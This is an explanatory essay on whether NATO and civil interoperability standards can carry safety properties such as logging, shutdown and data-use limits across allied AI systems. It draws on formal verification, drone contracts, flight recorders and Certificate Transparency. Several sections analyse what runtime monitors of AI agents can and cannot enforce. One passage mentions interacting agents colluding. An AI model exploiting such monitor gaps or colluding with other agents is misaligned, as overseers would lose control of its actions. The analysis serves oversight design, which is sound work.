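# Can interoperability requirements carry safety properties across allied AI systems?

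## Interoperability standards and allied AI systems

Allied states agree on technical standards so that equipment from different makers, run under different national rules, will work together. Some of that equipment now contains artificial intelligence (AI), and governments also want AI systems to keep records, stop when told, and stay within agreed limits. NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, already runs a shared AI system, the Maven Smart System, supplied by the American software company Palantir. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre calls it the alliance's first AI-enabled system for command and control, which means directing forces and tracking what they do, in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025).

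Maven links command and control systems across NATO's own organisation and runs AI models made by other companies. According to NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (2026), in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, the platform supports any model, including those of the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, with more to follow. A staff officer at a NATO headquarters may therefore be using one company's platform, another company's model and intelligence from several states, each of which sets its own conditions. In July 2026 NATO DIANA, the alliance's innovation accelerator, picked ten more companies for a programme built on Maven.

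DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system* reports that NATO signed the contract on 25 March 2025, after a procurement of only six months. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. Separately, the NATO Security Accreditation Board granted it full security accreditation to operate on the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said that this authorised its use for "everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". That permission is broad, but security accreditation covers only whether a system may handle classified information on a given network. The announcement contains no finding about how the Mistral or Meta models behave on that network.

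The allies also won't all use the same software at home. Poland has signed its own contract for Maven, Adamowski (2026) reported at the end of November in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. The German armed forces are doing without it, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Palantir versichert Europa*, despite Palantir's assurance that neither the company nor the US government could switch NATO's system off. Yet the allies intend to connect the systems they have. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) commits them to both "an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud" and powerful AI models. The result will be allied AI systems, meaning AI systems that different member states own or run, and that exchange data or commands or act on a shared task.

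### What interoperability means

The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) defines interoperability as the ability to "act together coherently, effectively and efficiently" towards the alliance's objectives. This definition applies to forces, including their people and procedures, as much as to machines. It does not require everyone to own the same equipment. An archived NATO page from 2012 gives a more modest technical condition, that equipment must be able to connect, communicate, and exchange data and services with other equipment.

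Two narrower terms are easy to confuse with it. Compatibility means that products are suitable for use together, under specific conditions, without unacceptable effects on each other; a radio and a radar on the same ship are compatible if neither drowns out the other. Interchangeability means that one product can take the place of another and meet the same requirements, as when a soldier loads a rifle with a cartridge from an ally's factory. (The directive also recognises commonality, where allies simply use the same doctrine, procedures or equipment.)

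The distinction between compatibility and interchangeability has some relevance to AI. Two language models that run on Maven are compatible with it, but whether they are interchangeable depends on which requirements they have to meet. Both may accept the same question and return an answer in the same form, even though one is wrong twice as often as the other.

Outside the military, "interoperability" also refers to agreement between laws. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, the connection between systems, from regulatory interoperability, the intentional overlap and consistency between rules, such as those of different countries. Either can exist without the other. For example, two states may have identical AI laws but computers that cannot exchange messages. Here, an interoperability standard means a published technical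 specification that lets systems from different makers or states exchange data, commands or parts.

Standards of this kind, and the arrangements around them, rely on three instruments:

- A **data format** fixes how information is laid out. A photograph from one company's phone opens on another company's computer because both follow the JPEG format.
- An **interface contract** fixes the messages a system must accept and send, with the conditions and responses the standard attaches to them. When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal sends the amount and the card details, and the bank's side must reply with an approval or a refusal.
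- **Certification** is a formal finding by a designated body that a system meets stated requirements. A licensed garage that inspects a car and passes it as roadworthy has certified it.

Formats, interface contracts and certification all have military counterparts. NATO's *Standardization* (2022) mentions formats for sharing intelligence, specifications that make national communications systems compatible, and the certification of units for the NATO Response Force. Only certification involves examining what is inside a system, since formats and interface contracts deal with what passes between two systems.

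### How a STANAG comes about

Allies commit themselves to a standard mainly through a NATO standardization agreement, or STANAG, which is a separate document from the standard it covers. For instance, STANAG 5524 records the nations' agreement to use the NATO Standardization Office's *NATO Interoperability Standards and Profiles* (2023).

The process starts with a need, raised through either a directive or a proposal. A summit, the North Atlantic Council or NATO's defence planners can issue a directive, which the allies have already endorsed and cannot reject. Otherwise, any interested party may submit a proposal, and the allies reply on whether the need is real and whether they have the capacity to meet it. A senior committee called the tasking authority then approves a task and gives it to a working group.

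The working group must first look for a suitable standard from outside NATO, then for an existing NATO standard that it could modify, then for a civil standards body willing to develop one jointly. It writes a new standard from scratch only if all of these fail. One result of this preference for civil work is STANAG 5665, which the allies ratified in February 2026 and which techUK's *The 18 month train* presents as aligned with the specifications that 3GPP writes for the world's mobile-phone networks. For a new standard, a custodian circulates drafts until the group agrees on one. The custodian also drafts the STANAG, which must state the interoperability requirement and list the specific actions that complete implementation.

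The drafts then go to the national capitals for ratification. Each ally works out what the standard would require, such as new equipment, revised training courses and changes to existing software, and sends one of six replies. It can ratify and implement the standard, or ratify it and implement it later. It can give either reply with reservations, which are formal statements that it will not apply some part of the standard. It can also decline to ratify, or declare that it is not participating.

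The tasking authority decides beforehand how much support a STANAG needs, based partly on which allies contribute most to the capability concerned. If the replies show enough support and nobody has objected, the NATO Standardization Office allows ten working days for a last objection. If none comes, its director promulgates (formally issues) the STANAG. If a staggered start would do harm, the STANAG can set a single date for everyone to switch. Any ally may change its reply at any time, and one that has not replied can still do so after promulgation, so a STANAG can be in force across the alliance before some members have taken a position on it.

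Each ally implements the standard through its own specifications, procurement programmes or doctrine and reports progress through an electronic tool. A STANAG can include equipment qualification among its listed actions if its drafters think it necessary. The directive also lists questions that allies "may consider" when judging whether implementation is complete, including whether it has been tested and whether specific tests have certified its conformity. These questions are optional, because the directive uses "may" to mark an option. NATO therefore gets much of its information about implementation from the implementing state. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* reasonably describes the whole system as basically voluntary.

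Under the directive, a standard qualifies for a STANAG only if it serves interoperability. A standard that recommends useful practice in equipment matters but has no bearing on interoperability gets a standardization recommendation, or STANREC, which is non-binding. A safety requirement, such as one that AI systems keep records, would therefore need an interoperability argument before it could go into a STANAG. Such arguments can succeed, as NATO's ammunition agreements show. They cover safety rules and tests as well as sizes, because an army that fires another army's shells needs to know that they are safe to handle. The argument is harder to make for an AI model that stays on its owner's servers and sends only its output across the border.

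### AI agents and the protocols that connect them

The systems to be connected are also changing, from language models that only produce text to AI agents that can act. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a language model on its own suggests a list of steps, which the user then carries out. An agent can take such steps itself, by searching a database, sending a message or starting another program. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes agents as "capable of autonomous actions". To act, an agent needs a connection to its tools, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, provides a common one. The agent's software sends a request that names a tool and gives the inputs, such as "search" and the words to search for, and the server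 that offers the tool runs it and returns the result. A developer who has put a tool behind an MCP server need not build a new connection for every agent.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card and, if it needs that help, delegate a task without a person arranging it. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols.

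A2A and MCP are both civil standards, and both have spread fast. More than 150 organisations back A2A. Developers download the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Since NATO's working groups have to consider outside standards first, such widely used protocols are obvious candidates if allies want their agents to work together. They are interface contracts in the sense given above, and how much safety their clauses require depends on the exact wording.

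### NATO's Principles of Responsible Use

NATO has stated what it wants from AI beyond connection. In the AI strategy that NATO adopted in 2021, the allies committed themselves to six Principles of Responsible Use, which apply to all types of AI application and across the whole life of a system:

- *Lawfulness*: development and use in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law.
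- *Responsibility and accountability*: appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility.
- *Explainability and traceability*: applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through "review methodologies, sources, and procedures".
- *Reliability*: well-defined uses, with testing and assurance of safety, security and robustness within those uses.
- *Governability*: appropriate interaction between human and machine, a means of spotting and heading off effects that nobody intended, and the option of "disengagement or deactivation" when a system behaves in unintended ways.
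- *Bias mitigation*: proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

Two of these principles, traceability and governability, come close to what an engineer would call logging and shutdown, but they are less specific. Under traceability, the strategy does not specify which events a system must record, in what format, or how long its owner must keep the record. Under governability, it does not specify who may order a system to deactivate, over what channel, how quickly the system must shut down, or whether an ally may stop a system it does not own. The principles are commitments by governments about how they will develop and use AI, so testing a piece of software against them requires first deciding what they mean for that software. The strategy allows verification at NATO level, at national level, or both. It also treats the principles as a baseline, since some allies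 already had their own.

NATO's AI strategy presents its six principles of responsible use as a contribution to interoperability. The principles are meant to provide coherence for NATO and its members "to enable interoperability", presumably because allies will connect their systems more readily if they trust how the others build and use them. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept all six principles and also aimed to increase interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance and to expand the standards, assessment templates and review processes that put responsible use into practice. It also envisaged a recommended baseline for testing and certifying AI. It does not specify whether the standards for connecting systems should also be the standards for responsible use.

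Maven can enforce a restriction that a nation places on its data. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, explained that a nation may supply an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. The task force can tag the image's metadata with that condition, and Maven then keeps the image out of its targeting workflows, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore". This works because Maven both reads the tag and enforces it. If the image then goes to an ally's own system, which comes from a different maker but follows the same data format, the tag will arrive intact and the system will be able to read it. But the format doesn't determine whether that system will also keep the image away from its targeting software.

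## What it means for a standard to carry a safety property

A nation that tags an image as not for targeting can rely on Maven to obey the tag, but it has no such assurance about an ally's own system that reads the same format. For a standard to close that gap it would have to *carry* the safety property, which means that every system the allies accept for connection in fact has it. In symbols, where Acc is the set of accepted systems and P the property:

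∀x: x ∈ Acc ⇒ x has P

(∀ means "for every", ∈ means "belongs to", ⇒ means "implies", and ∃, used further down, means "there is".) The definition is strict. If one accepted drone in a hundred ignores a stop command, the standard does not carry shutdown, even though it may have helped a lot with the other ninety-nine.

Sharing a principle is much weaker than sharing a standard that carries a safety property. Two NATO members could both follow the principle of governability and still field drones that only their own operators can stop.

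Security is separate from safety because it concerns whether attackers can read the traffic, forge a command or break in. An encrypted link can deliver a genuine stop command to a drone that has no code for stopping. Safety and security sometimes overlap, since a log is less reliable if an intruder can edit it.

An ally cannot test a maker's promise at the point of connection, even if the promise is true, as Palantir's assurance about switching off NATO's system may be. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) makes a related argument that training, where developers mostly try to instil safety, cannot suffice for AI agents that run code, alter files and send messages. It proposes a contract that the harness, the software around the model, enforces while the agent runs, and that leaves evidence for others to check. An audit of the titles of all 28,560 papers accepted at three leading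 machine-learning conferences from 2023 to 2025 found 8 to 12 times as many on training as on deployment. Titles are weak evidence of a paper's contents, but an imbalance of that size would probably remain after a closer reading.

### The argument in five premises

The case for spreading safety properties through interoperability standards runs as follows:

1. Allies value connection enough to pay the cost of conforming.
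2. Drafters can write the property as a requirement.
3. Someone other than the builder can check it.
4. The property survives when allies combine conforming systems.
5. The allies refuse systems that fail.

Therefore the connected systems have the property.

The conclusion follows from the premises, provided that the system that connects is the same one that passed the check. A supplier that replaces the language model inside an agent a month after the test has, for this purpose, built a new system. The premise about cost serves a different purpose from the others. Without it, the standard could still carry the property, but only because hardly anyone would have connected under it. Because the premises may hold for logging but fail for a limit on behaviour, the argument has to be checked separately for each property.

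### Paying to connect

An ally that finds a safety clause burdensome can avoid complying with it by keeping the system off the shared network and passing results on through a liaison officer, or by ratifying the STANAG with a reservation against that clause. The largest allies gain the least from connecting because they have their own satellites, drones and models, yet their systems are the ones the other allies most want to reach. A clause that drives the largest allies away adds very little safety.

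NATO already collects the allies' replies to each standardization agreement (STANAG), and these would settle whether allies will accept a safety requirement in order to connect their systems. If a new edition adds a safety clause and the replies don't change, the allies think connecting is worth accepting the clause. Many new reservations against that clause would show that they want to connect without it.

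### Writing the property down

A requirement can be precise and still miss what its drafters cared about. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on binding commitments by AI agents, gives the example of an agent that records a payment as within budget. The record satisfies the contract but does not show that the service charged no additional fees. A proof of compliance shows that a system meets a requirement under a model of the world, and someone still has to show that the model is accurate.

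*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Writing this rule formally requires a definition of "send", and a program may have many ways of sending, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". If the drafter misses one, a program can obey the written rule and still leak the file.

The properties that allies most want from AI systems may be the hardest to write as requirements. A standard can require a system to stop within two seconds of a stop message. NATO's principle of governability is closer to "stop when behaving in an unintended way", which becomes a requirement only once somebody lists the unintended behaviours, and the principle exists largely to cover behaviours that nobody thought to list. If a clause only recommends a property, as some clauses in MCP do, a system can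 also conform to the standard without having that property.

Schneider suggests checking whether a formal rule matches an informal goal with the usual methods of software engineering: deriving consequences from the rule, trying it on particular scenarios, or building a prototype and observing it. An adversarial test would be more decisive for a STANAG clause. Several teams of engineers would each try to build something that conforms to the clause but that its drafters would still call unsafe. If good teams fail, the clause probably captures the property.

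### Checking from outside

How much an outsider can check depends partly on the logical form of the property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, in which a program that halts repeats its last state forever. A property P is a set of such runs, and a system has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set.

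What they call a *safety property* forbids some "bad thing". Writing σᵢ for the first i states of σ, and β for any way of continuing, P is a safety property in their sense if, for every run σ:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

In words, if a run breaks the property, there is an identifiable point by which it has done so, and nothing later can make good the breach. A *liveness property* instead requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. P is one if, for every finite beginning α:

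∃β: αβ ∈ P

In words, however badly things have gone so far, the run can still come right.

Whether a property counts as "safety" in this formal sense doesn't depend on whether it prevents harm. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is serving requests in the order they arrive, and a shop that serves customers out of order injures nobody. "After a stop command the drone eventually lands" limits harm, so it is a safety property in the ordinary sense, but formally it is a liveness property. *Never-property* would be a better name for the formal notion because it would leave "safety" with its ordinary meaning.

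Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a never-property and a liveness property. For example, the rule that a drone must transmit its position until it lands, and must land, splits into never going silent before landing and eventually landing. A finite record can show a breach of the first part but not the second, because a drone that has not landed yet might still land. Drafters can avoid this problem by setting a deadline. "Lands within ten minutes" is a never-property, since a drone still in the air after ten minutes has permanently broken it.

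AI agents raise the same difficulty. The ContrAgent system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls against a contract while the agent runs. A rule may have the form G(trig → F resp), meaning that whenever a trigger occurs, such as a refund request, the required response eventually follows. Until the run ends, ContrAgent may only be able to report "active", which means that the contract has not been permanently breached so far but a required response may still be due.

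#### What a monitor can prevent

Preventing a breach is harder than finding one in a record. Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a system step by step and halts it just before a breach. The monitor knows what has happened in the present run and nothing else, so the rule must apply to each run on its own. It must also meet two conditions, where τ is a finite beginning and P may now contain finite runs as well as endless ones:

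τ ∉ P ⇒ ∀σ: τσ ∉ P

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i: σᵢ ∉ P

If a sequence of steps begins unacceptably, no later steps can make it acceptable, and every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a never-property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only never-properties. In an online sale, for example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing.

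Nor can it enforce every never-property. A limit of so many seconds on how long anyone waits for a resource is one, and to enforce it the monitor would have to stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into an exact test. They separate the actions that a monitor can prevent from the set O of actions that it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. Let U be the set of runs that could occur at all, for instance those in which time keeps passing. The main condition is that, for every run σ in U:

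σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i: σᵢ does not end in an action from O, and ∀τ: σᵢτ ∉ P ∩ U

A monitor can enforce a rule exactly when the rule meets three conditions. The first is that every breach must become irreversible at an action the monitor could have prevented. The other two are technical. Doing nothing must be acceptable, and a computer must be able to decide which finite beginnings of a run can still lead to an acceptable one. "No login for three time units after a failure" is enforceable because the monitor can block the logins, even though it cannot prevent the failure. "Every request gets a delivery within three time units" is not enforceable because the breach is caused by time passing, which the monitor cannot stop.

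For a drone, loss of contact, wind and the passing of time all belong in O, but an on-board monitor can block weapon release. It could therefore enforce "no weapon release while out of contact". For "land within ten minutes", the deadline would let the monitor detect and report a failure to land, but the monitor could not enforce the landing. Halting the target is also a worse remedy for an aircraft at 1,000 m than for a computer program. A drone would need one of the more powerful monitors that Basin and colleagues mention, which can insert and suppress actions.

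Drafters need not wait for a failure to find out which kind of clause they have written. If a rule fits a finite-state machine, a computer can decide whether it is enforceable, Basin and colleagues show, and can then construct the monitor. (The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the work may grow steeply with the size of the rule.)

#### Properties that no single run reveals

Some properties escape any inspection of runs one by one. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a hyperproperty H as a set of sets of runs, each of which is a whole system that the rule permits. If M is the set of all runs that a system can produce, then:

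M has P when M ⊆ P

M has H when M ∈ H

An inspector can judge an ordinary property by looking at each run separately, but must judge a hyperproperty by looking at all the runs together. One example is an average response time of under one second across all runs. Another is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance see. NATO's principle of bias mitigation seems to have the same form, since an inspector cannot tell from one decision about one person whether a system treats similar cases alike.

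A tester can still check some of these properties. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k runs, compared side by side, are always enough to expose a breach, the tester can run k copies of the system together and check an ordinary never-property of the whole set. This method does not work for average response time, because any finite collection of slow responses could come from a system that is fast on average.

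Certifying software and then accepting updates can be unsafe even when the updates add no new behavior. Suppose a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they don't depend on it. If its maker then removes the first two options, the new version does nothing the old one couldn't have done, but it reveals the secret every time.

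The biggest obstacle to outside checking, though, is limited access. These methods require a record of the system's steps or the freedom to restart it, but an ally connected to the system sees only the messages it receives. The owner may refuse to share more on grounds of secrecy. A blind trial would show whether the access allies actually grant is enough. The builder supplies several versions of a system, some with the property deliberately removed, and an outside team tries to identify those versions. If the team misses half of them, its certificate is weak evidence that a system has the property.

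### Combining conforming systems

Suppose that every system has passed. To work out what follows when they operate together, engineers use *assume-guarantee contracts*. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, had in mind industries such as cars and aerospace, where many suppliers build parts of one product. They define a contract as a pair (A, G). The assumption A is the set of runs in which the surroundings behave as the component needs, and the promise G is the set in which the component does what it should. A component with the set of runs M satisfies the contract if:

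M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, whenever the surroundings keep to the assumption, the component keeps its promise. If they do not, it owes nothing.

When two components work together, each belongs to the other's surroundings. Their combined contract is:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

In words, the combined contract promises that both components' promises hold, and it assumes that both assumptions hold in any run where those promises do. The outside world need not supply anything that one component's promise secures for the other. (The formula requires each G to include every run outside its own A, which doesn't change which components satisfy the contract.) Benveniste and colleagues prove that if each component satisfies its own contract, the pair satisfies the combined one, which seems to be what an alliance needs.

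#### Two drones at one rally point

Two allies fly drones over the same area under a standard that requires a drone that loses contact to climb to 1,000 m and fly to the rally point named in its mission plan. Each drone then circles there until contact returns. Inspectors in each country test their own drone and pass it. On one mission, both plans name the same rally point and a jammer cuts both drones' links. The drones climb to 1,000 m, fly to the same spot and collide.

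Neither contract contained any assumption, so A₁ and A₂ were each the set of all runs. Gᵢ was the set of runs in which drone i obeys the clause. The theorem guaranteed G₁ ∩ G₂, in which both drones obey, and both did. But the allies wanted D, the set of runs in which the drones never collide, and some runs in G₁ ∩ G₂ are outside D. Monitors would not have prevented the collision. Schneider showed that several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once, but these two would have enforced only G₁ and G₂, which the drones already satisfied.

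The clause had worked in tests because the air around the rally point was empty, which nobody had written down. Let each drone have a reserved block of air, Bᵢ, that holds its climb, its route and its rally point. The missing assumption is then:

Aᵢ: while drone i is out of contact, no other aircraft enters Bᵢ

Once the contract includes this, the fault can be found by reading it. With a single rally point the two blocks overlap, so each drone breaks the other's assumption by keeping its own promise. The combined assumption therefore excludes every run in which two conforming drones are both out of contact long enough to arrive. In effect, the allies would be relying on the enemy not to jam both drones for that long at the same time.

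The assumption exposes the conflict, but preventing a collision also requires someone to have a duty to make it true. The repaired clause therefore adds guarantees that drone i stays inside Bᵢ while out of contact and that it never enters a block reserved for another drone. Planners must assign blocks that do not overlap. Each drone's guarantees now satisfy the other's assumption, which depends on the outside world only to keep third parties away. If both drones lose contact, drone 1 stays in B₁ and drone 2 stays in B₂, and the two blocks have no point in common.

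This repair suits an interoperability standard rather well. Reserved blocks are data, so the allies can exchange them before take-off, and either side's computer can reject an overlap without seeing inside the other's drone. (Airliners, by contrast, coordinate their avoiding manoeuvres in flight.)

The promise to stay out is unconditional, however, and a real drone might not manage that. An intruder could force it to swerve out of its own block and into its neighbour's. Each drone then keeps out only as long as the other does, and the reasoning goes round in a circle. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines contracts of this shape. Each agent i has an obligation φᵢ and may assume everyone else's:

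Aᵢ = the conjunction of φⱼ for all j ≠ i

Every agent relies on the others to meet their obligations while it meets its own. This circular reasoning works because the paper restricts the obligations to never-properties. If both drones start inside their own blocks, any breach must have a first moment, and up to that moment each drone has had everything it relied on. The reasoning fails for liveness properties, since two drones that must each leave the rally point once the other has left can wait there for ever.

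#### Chance, and assumptions nobody wrote

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) finds that older methods for software contracts do not transfer directly to AI agents, because agents take instructions in ordinary language and behave partly at random. It measures what happens when agents that each satisfy their contracts with a certain probability are combined, without assuming that they fail independently. Independence matters a great deal for backups. Two monitors that each miss 1% of dangerous orders will both miss the same order once in 10,000 if their misses are unrelated, but once in 100 if they run on the same model and miss the same orders. Allies who buy from the same few model makers may well be closer to once in 100.

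A sceptic could accept all of this but object that the list of assumptions has no end. The rally point is an easy case because everyone knows that aircraft can collide. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that interacting agents may behave harmfully as a group, for example by colluding or failing to coordinate, in ways that the known properties of each agent do not necessarily predict.

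In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) accept that an interface description generally gives other builders too little information to work from safely. They propose making hidden assumptions explicit and assigning responsibility for each. They also cite 2008 industry figures in which 63% of integration, test and verification tasks in the car industry ran late, a higher share than in any other design phase. Those figures are old and measure delays, not safety, but they fit the view that engineers often discover conflicts only when they put the parts together.

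Joint exercises could settle whether a standard carries a given safety property. Testers would connect systems that have each passed alone, cut their links, delay their messages, feed them bad data, and count the failures that had not appeared in single-system tests. They would then check whether the standard's drafters can trace each failure to an assumption they could have written into it. If new kinds of failure keep appearing at the same rate from one exercise to the next, allies should not rely on the property to hold when their systems are combined.

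### Refusing the systems that fail

A test protects nobody if the alliance connects systems that fail it. The pressure to do so will be greatest in a crisis, when the alliance is short of drones and the one that failed belongs to an ally whose troops are under fire. Refusing to connect the drone may then seem more dangerous than connecting it, and sometimes refusing will be more dangerous.

Somebody must also control the connection. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) lists standard protocols as one of four pillars of a secure open network of agents, along with registration and discovery, the vetting of resources, and governance. A protocol can define a well-formed message, but whoever runs the register or governs the network has to reject well-formed messages from an agent that failed its test. Among allies, that role is as much political as technical, as the practice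 of national exceptions shows.

A register of failed tests can show whether a standard carries a safety property, if it records whether each failure led to refusal, repair or a waiver. An empty register could mean that every system conforms, or that no inspector has been willing to fail an ally's equipment. Submitting a system with a known defect would show which.

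## Logging: record formats and the duty to record

A log is a record that a system makes of its own activity as it runs. Logging should be the easiest safety property for a standard to carry, since keeping a record of what a drone does barely restricts what it can do. But "logging" covers four requirements that drafters often run together:

1. a common format, so that one ally's software can read another's records;
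2. a duty to record, so that there are records to read;
3. a duty to keep them until somebody needs them;
4. a right to read them, for people other than the owner.

A format secures only itself. Let R be the set of records a system has made, and E the set of events that ought to be in them. The format clause and the duty to record are then:

∀r ∈ R: r is in the agreed format

∀e ∈ E ∃r ∈ R: r describes e

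The format clause applies only to records that exist, so a system that records nothing satisfies it. A system also satisfies it if it deletes its correctly formatted records every night or if its owner never shows them to anyone.

### Flight recorders

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and altitude, and a cockpit voice recorder, which picks up radio traffic, conversation and the sounds of the flight deck. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for both, and states write these into national law.

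Cockpit voice recorders have long had standard fittings. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) summarises a comment from the recorder maker L3Harris that common design standards can make it simple to swap one recorder for another. An aircraft flies equally well with a recorder that holds 2 hours of sound or one that holds 25. Settling the number of hours was a separate task that took much longer.

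The first cockpit voice recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes. Later ones held two hours before recording over the oldest sound. In 2016 ICAO adopted a 25-hour standard for commercial aircraft over 27,000 kg built after 1 January 2021, and the European Union set the same threshold. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO reasoned that a recorder has to cover long flights, the work before and after them, and delays.

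The United States kept to two hours. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked for 25 hours in 2018, after a near miss at San Francisco. An Air Canada jet had lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two waiting aircraft before it climbed away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had recorded over the approach. The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which it had lost recordings this way, and has since counted at least 14 more.

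One of the later losses was on Alaska Airlines flight 1282. On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of the Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the crew landed safely. Nobody then pulled the circuit breaker that stops the voice recorder, as someone should have, and the maintenance team that went to fetch the recorder arrived at about the two-hour mark, according to the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, in the Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024). The recording was lost, and Homendy told the Associated Press (2024) that investigators lacked the audio they needed to understand fully what the crew had faced.

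The aircraft was about ten weeks old, so a US rule that matched ICAO's would have covered it, and the recording would almost certainly have survived. The FAA had proposed such a rule a month before the accident. Congress then required 25-hour recorders on new airliners from 16 May 2025 and gave operators until May 2030 to refit existing airliners. The FAA issued its final rule, which extends the requirement to smaller new aircraft, in February 2026, almost ten years after ICAO's decision.

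Cost explains little of this delay for new aircraft, since the FAA estimates that the longer recorder adds at most $5,209 to each. Refitting is more expensive. The FAA estimated equipment costs of $25,000 per recorder, or about $582 million for the 23,273 aircraft in the current fleet.

The San Francisco case is probably the more useful one for AI. When a panel blows out, everyone knows at once to save the recording, but an AI system that mistakes a school for a depot may show no sign of it for months. Records have to be kept for longer than people take to notice a mistake, and storage is cheap enough that drafters can usually set a long retention period.

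#### Who may listen

Investigators have a right to the recording, but rules limit what they may do with it. In the United States, the NTSB usually takes the recorder after an accident, and the FAA may obtain the data through the NTSB, but regulations bar the FAA from using the recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* explains that amendments ICAO brought into effect in 2019 restrict recorder data to safety-related purposes, with safeguards.

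Pilots still objected to the longer recordings. Thirty-seven of the 114 comments on the FAA's proposal raised privacy concerns, and some commenters warned that crews would censor themselves if an employer could misread 25 hours of their conversation. The FAA replied that its own handling of recordings would not change, but conceded that it has no power over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back. Allies negotiating access to one another's logs should expect the same worry, because an agreement that governs only investigators' access leaves the owner free to use the log against its own staff.

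Aviation rules also settle which states may take part in an accident investigation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, the state where an accident happens investigates it, and the states of the aircraft's registry, operator, designer and manufacturer may each send a representative with access to the evidence. An accident involving allied AI systems would need a similar list, including the state whose company trained the model.

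### Certificate Transparency

An airliner does not check whether another airliner has a working recorder before flying in the same airspace, but web browsers make a similar kind of check several times a minute.

When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the bank's domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue these, and a browser accepts certificates from dozens of them. This arrangement is weak because any one authority can vouch for any site. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued more than 500 false certificates, one of which let somebody impersonate Google to users in Iran. The owners of the affected domain names had no list of issued certificates to check.

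Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google designed and the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2013, supplies that list. In its usual form it works as follows:

1. Before it issues a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs, which independent organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed, timestamped receipt. The receipt is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
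3. The authority puts the receipts inside the finished certificate and gives it to the website.
4. A visitor's browser receives the certificate and checks the signatures on the receipts against its own list of trusted logs. Chrome requires two or three receipts, depending on how long the certificate is valid.
5. If there are too few valid receipts, the browser shows an error page and does not load the site.

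Anyone can search the logs, so a company can watch for certificates in its own name. In September 2015 Google found that a subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never asked for.

The logs are also hard to rewrite. Each one computes a *hash* of every entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry changes. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single fingerprint, the root, represents the whole log. To prove that an entry belongs under a given root, the log supplies only the neighbouring fingerprints needed to recompute that root, about log₂ n of them for n entries, or 20 for a million.

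Chrome has required log receipts for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple for those issued after 15 October 2018. Desktop Firefox added the check in February 2025. Chrome and Apple's Safari together account for roughly four-fifths of web browsing, so most visitors' browsers will reject a certificate if the issuing authority hasn't logged it. The logs now hold billions of entries.

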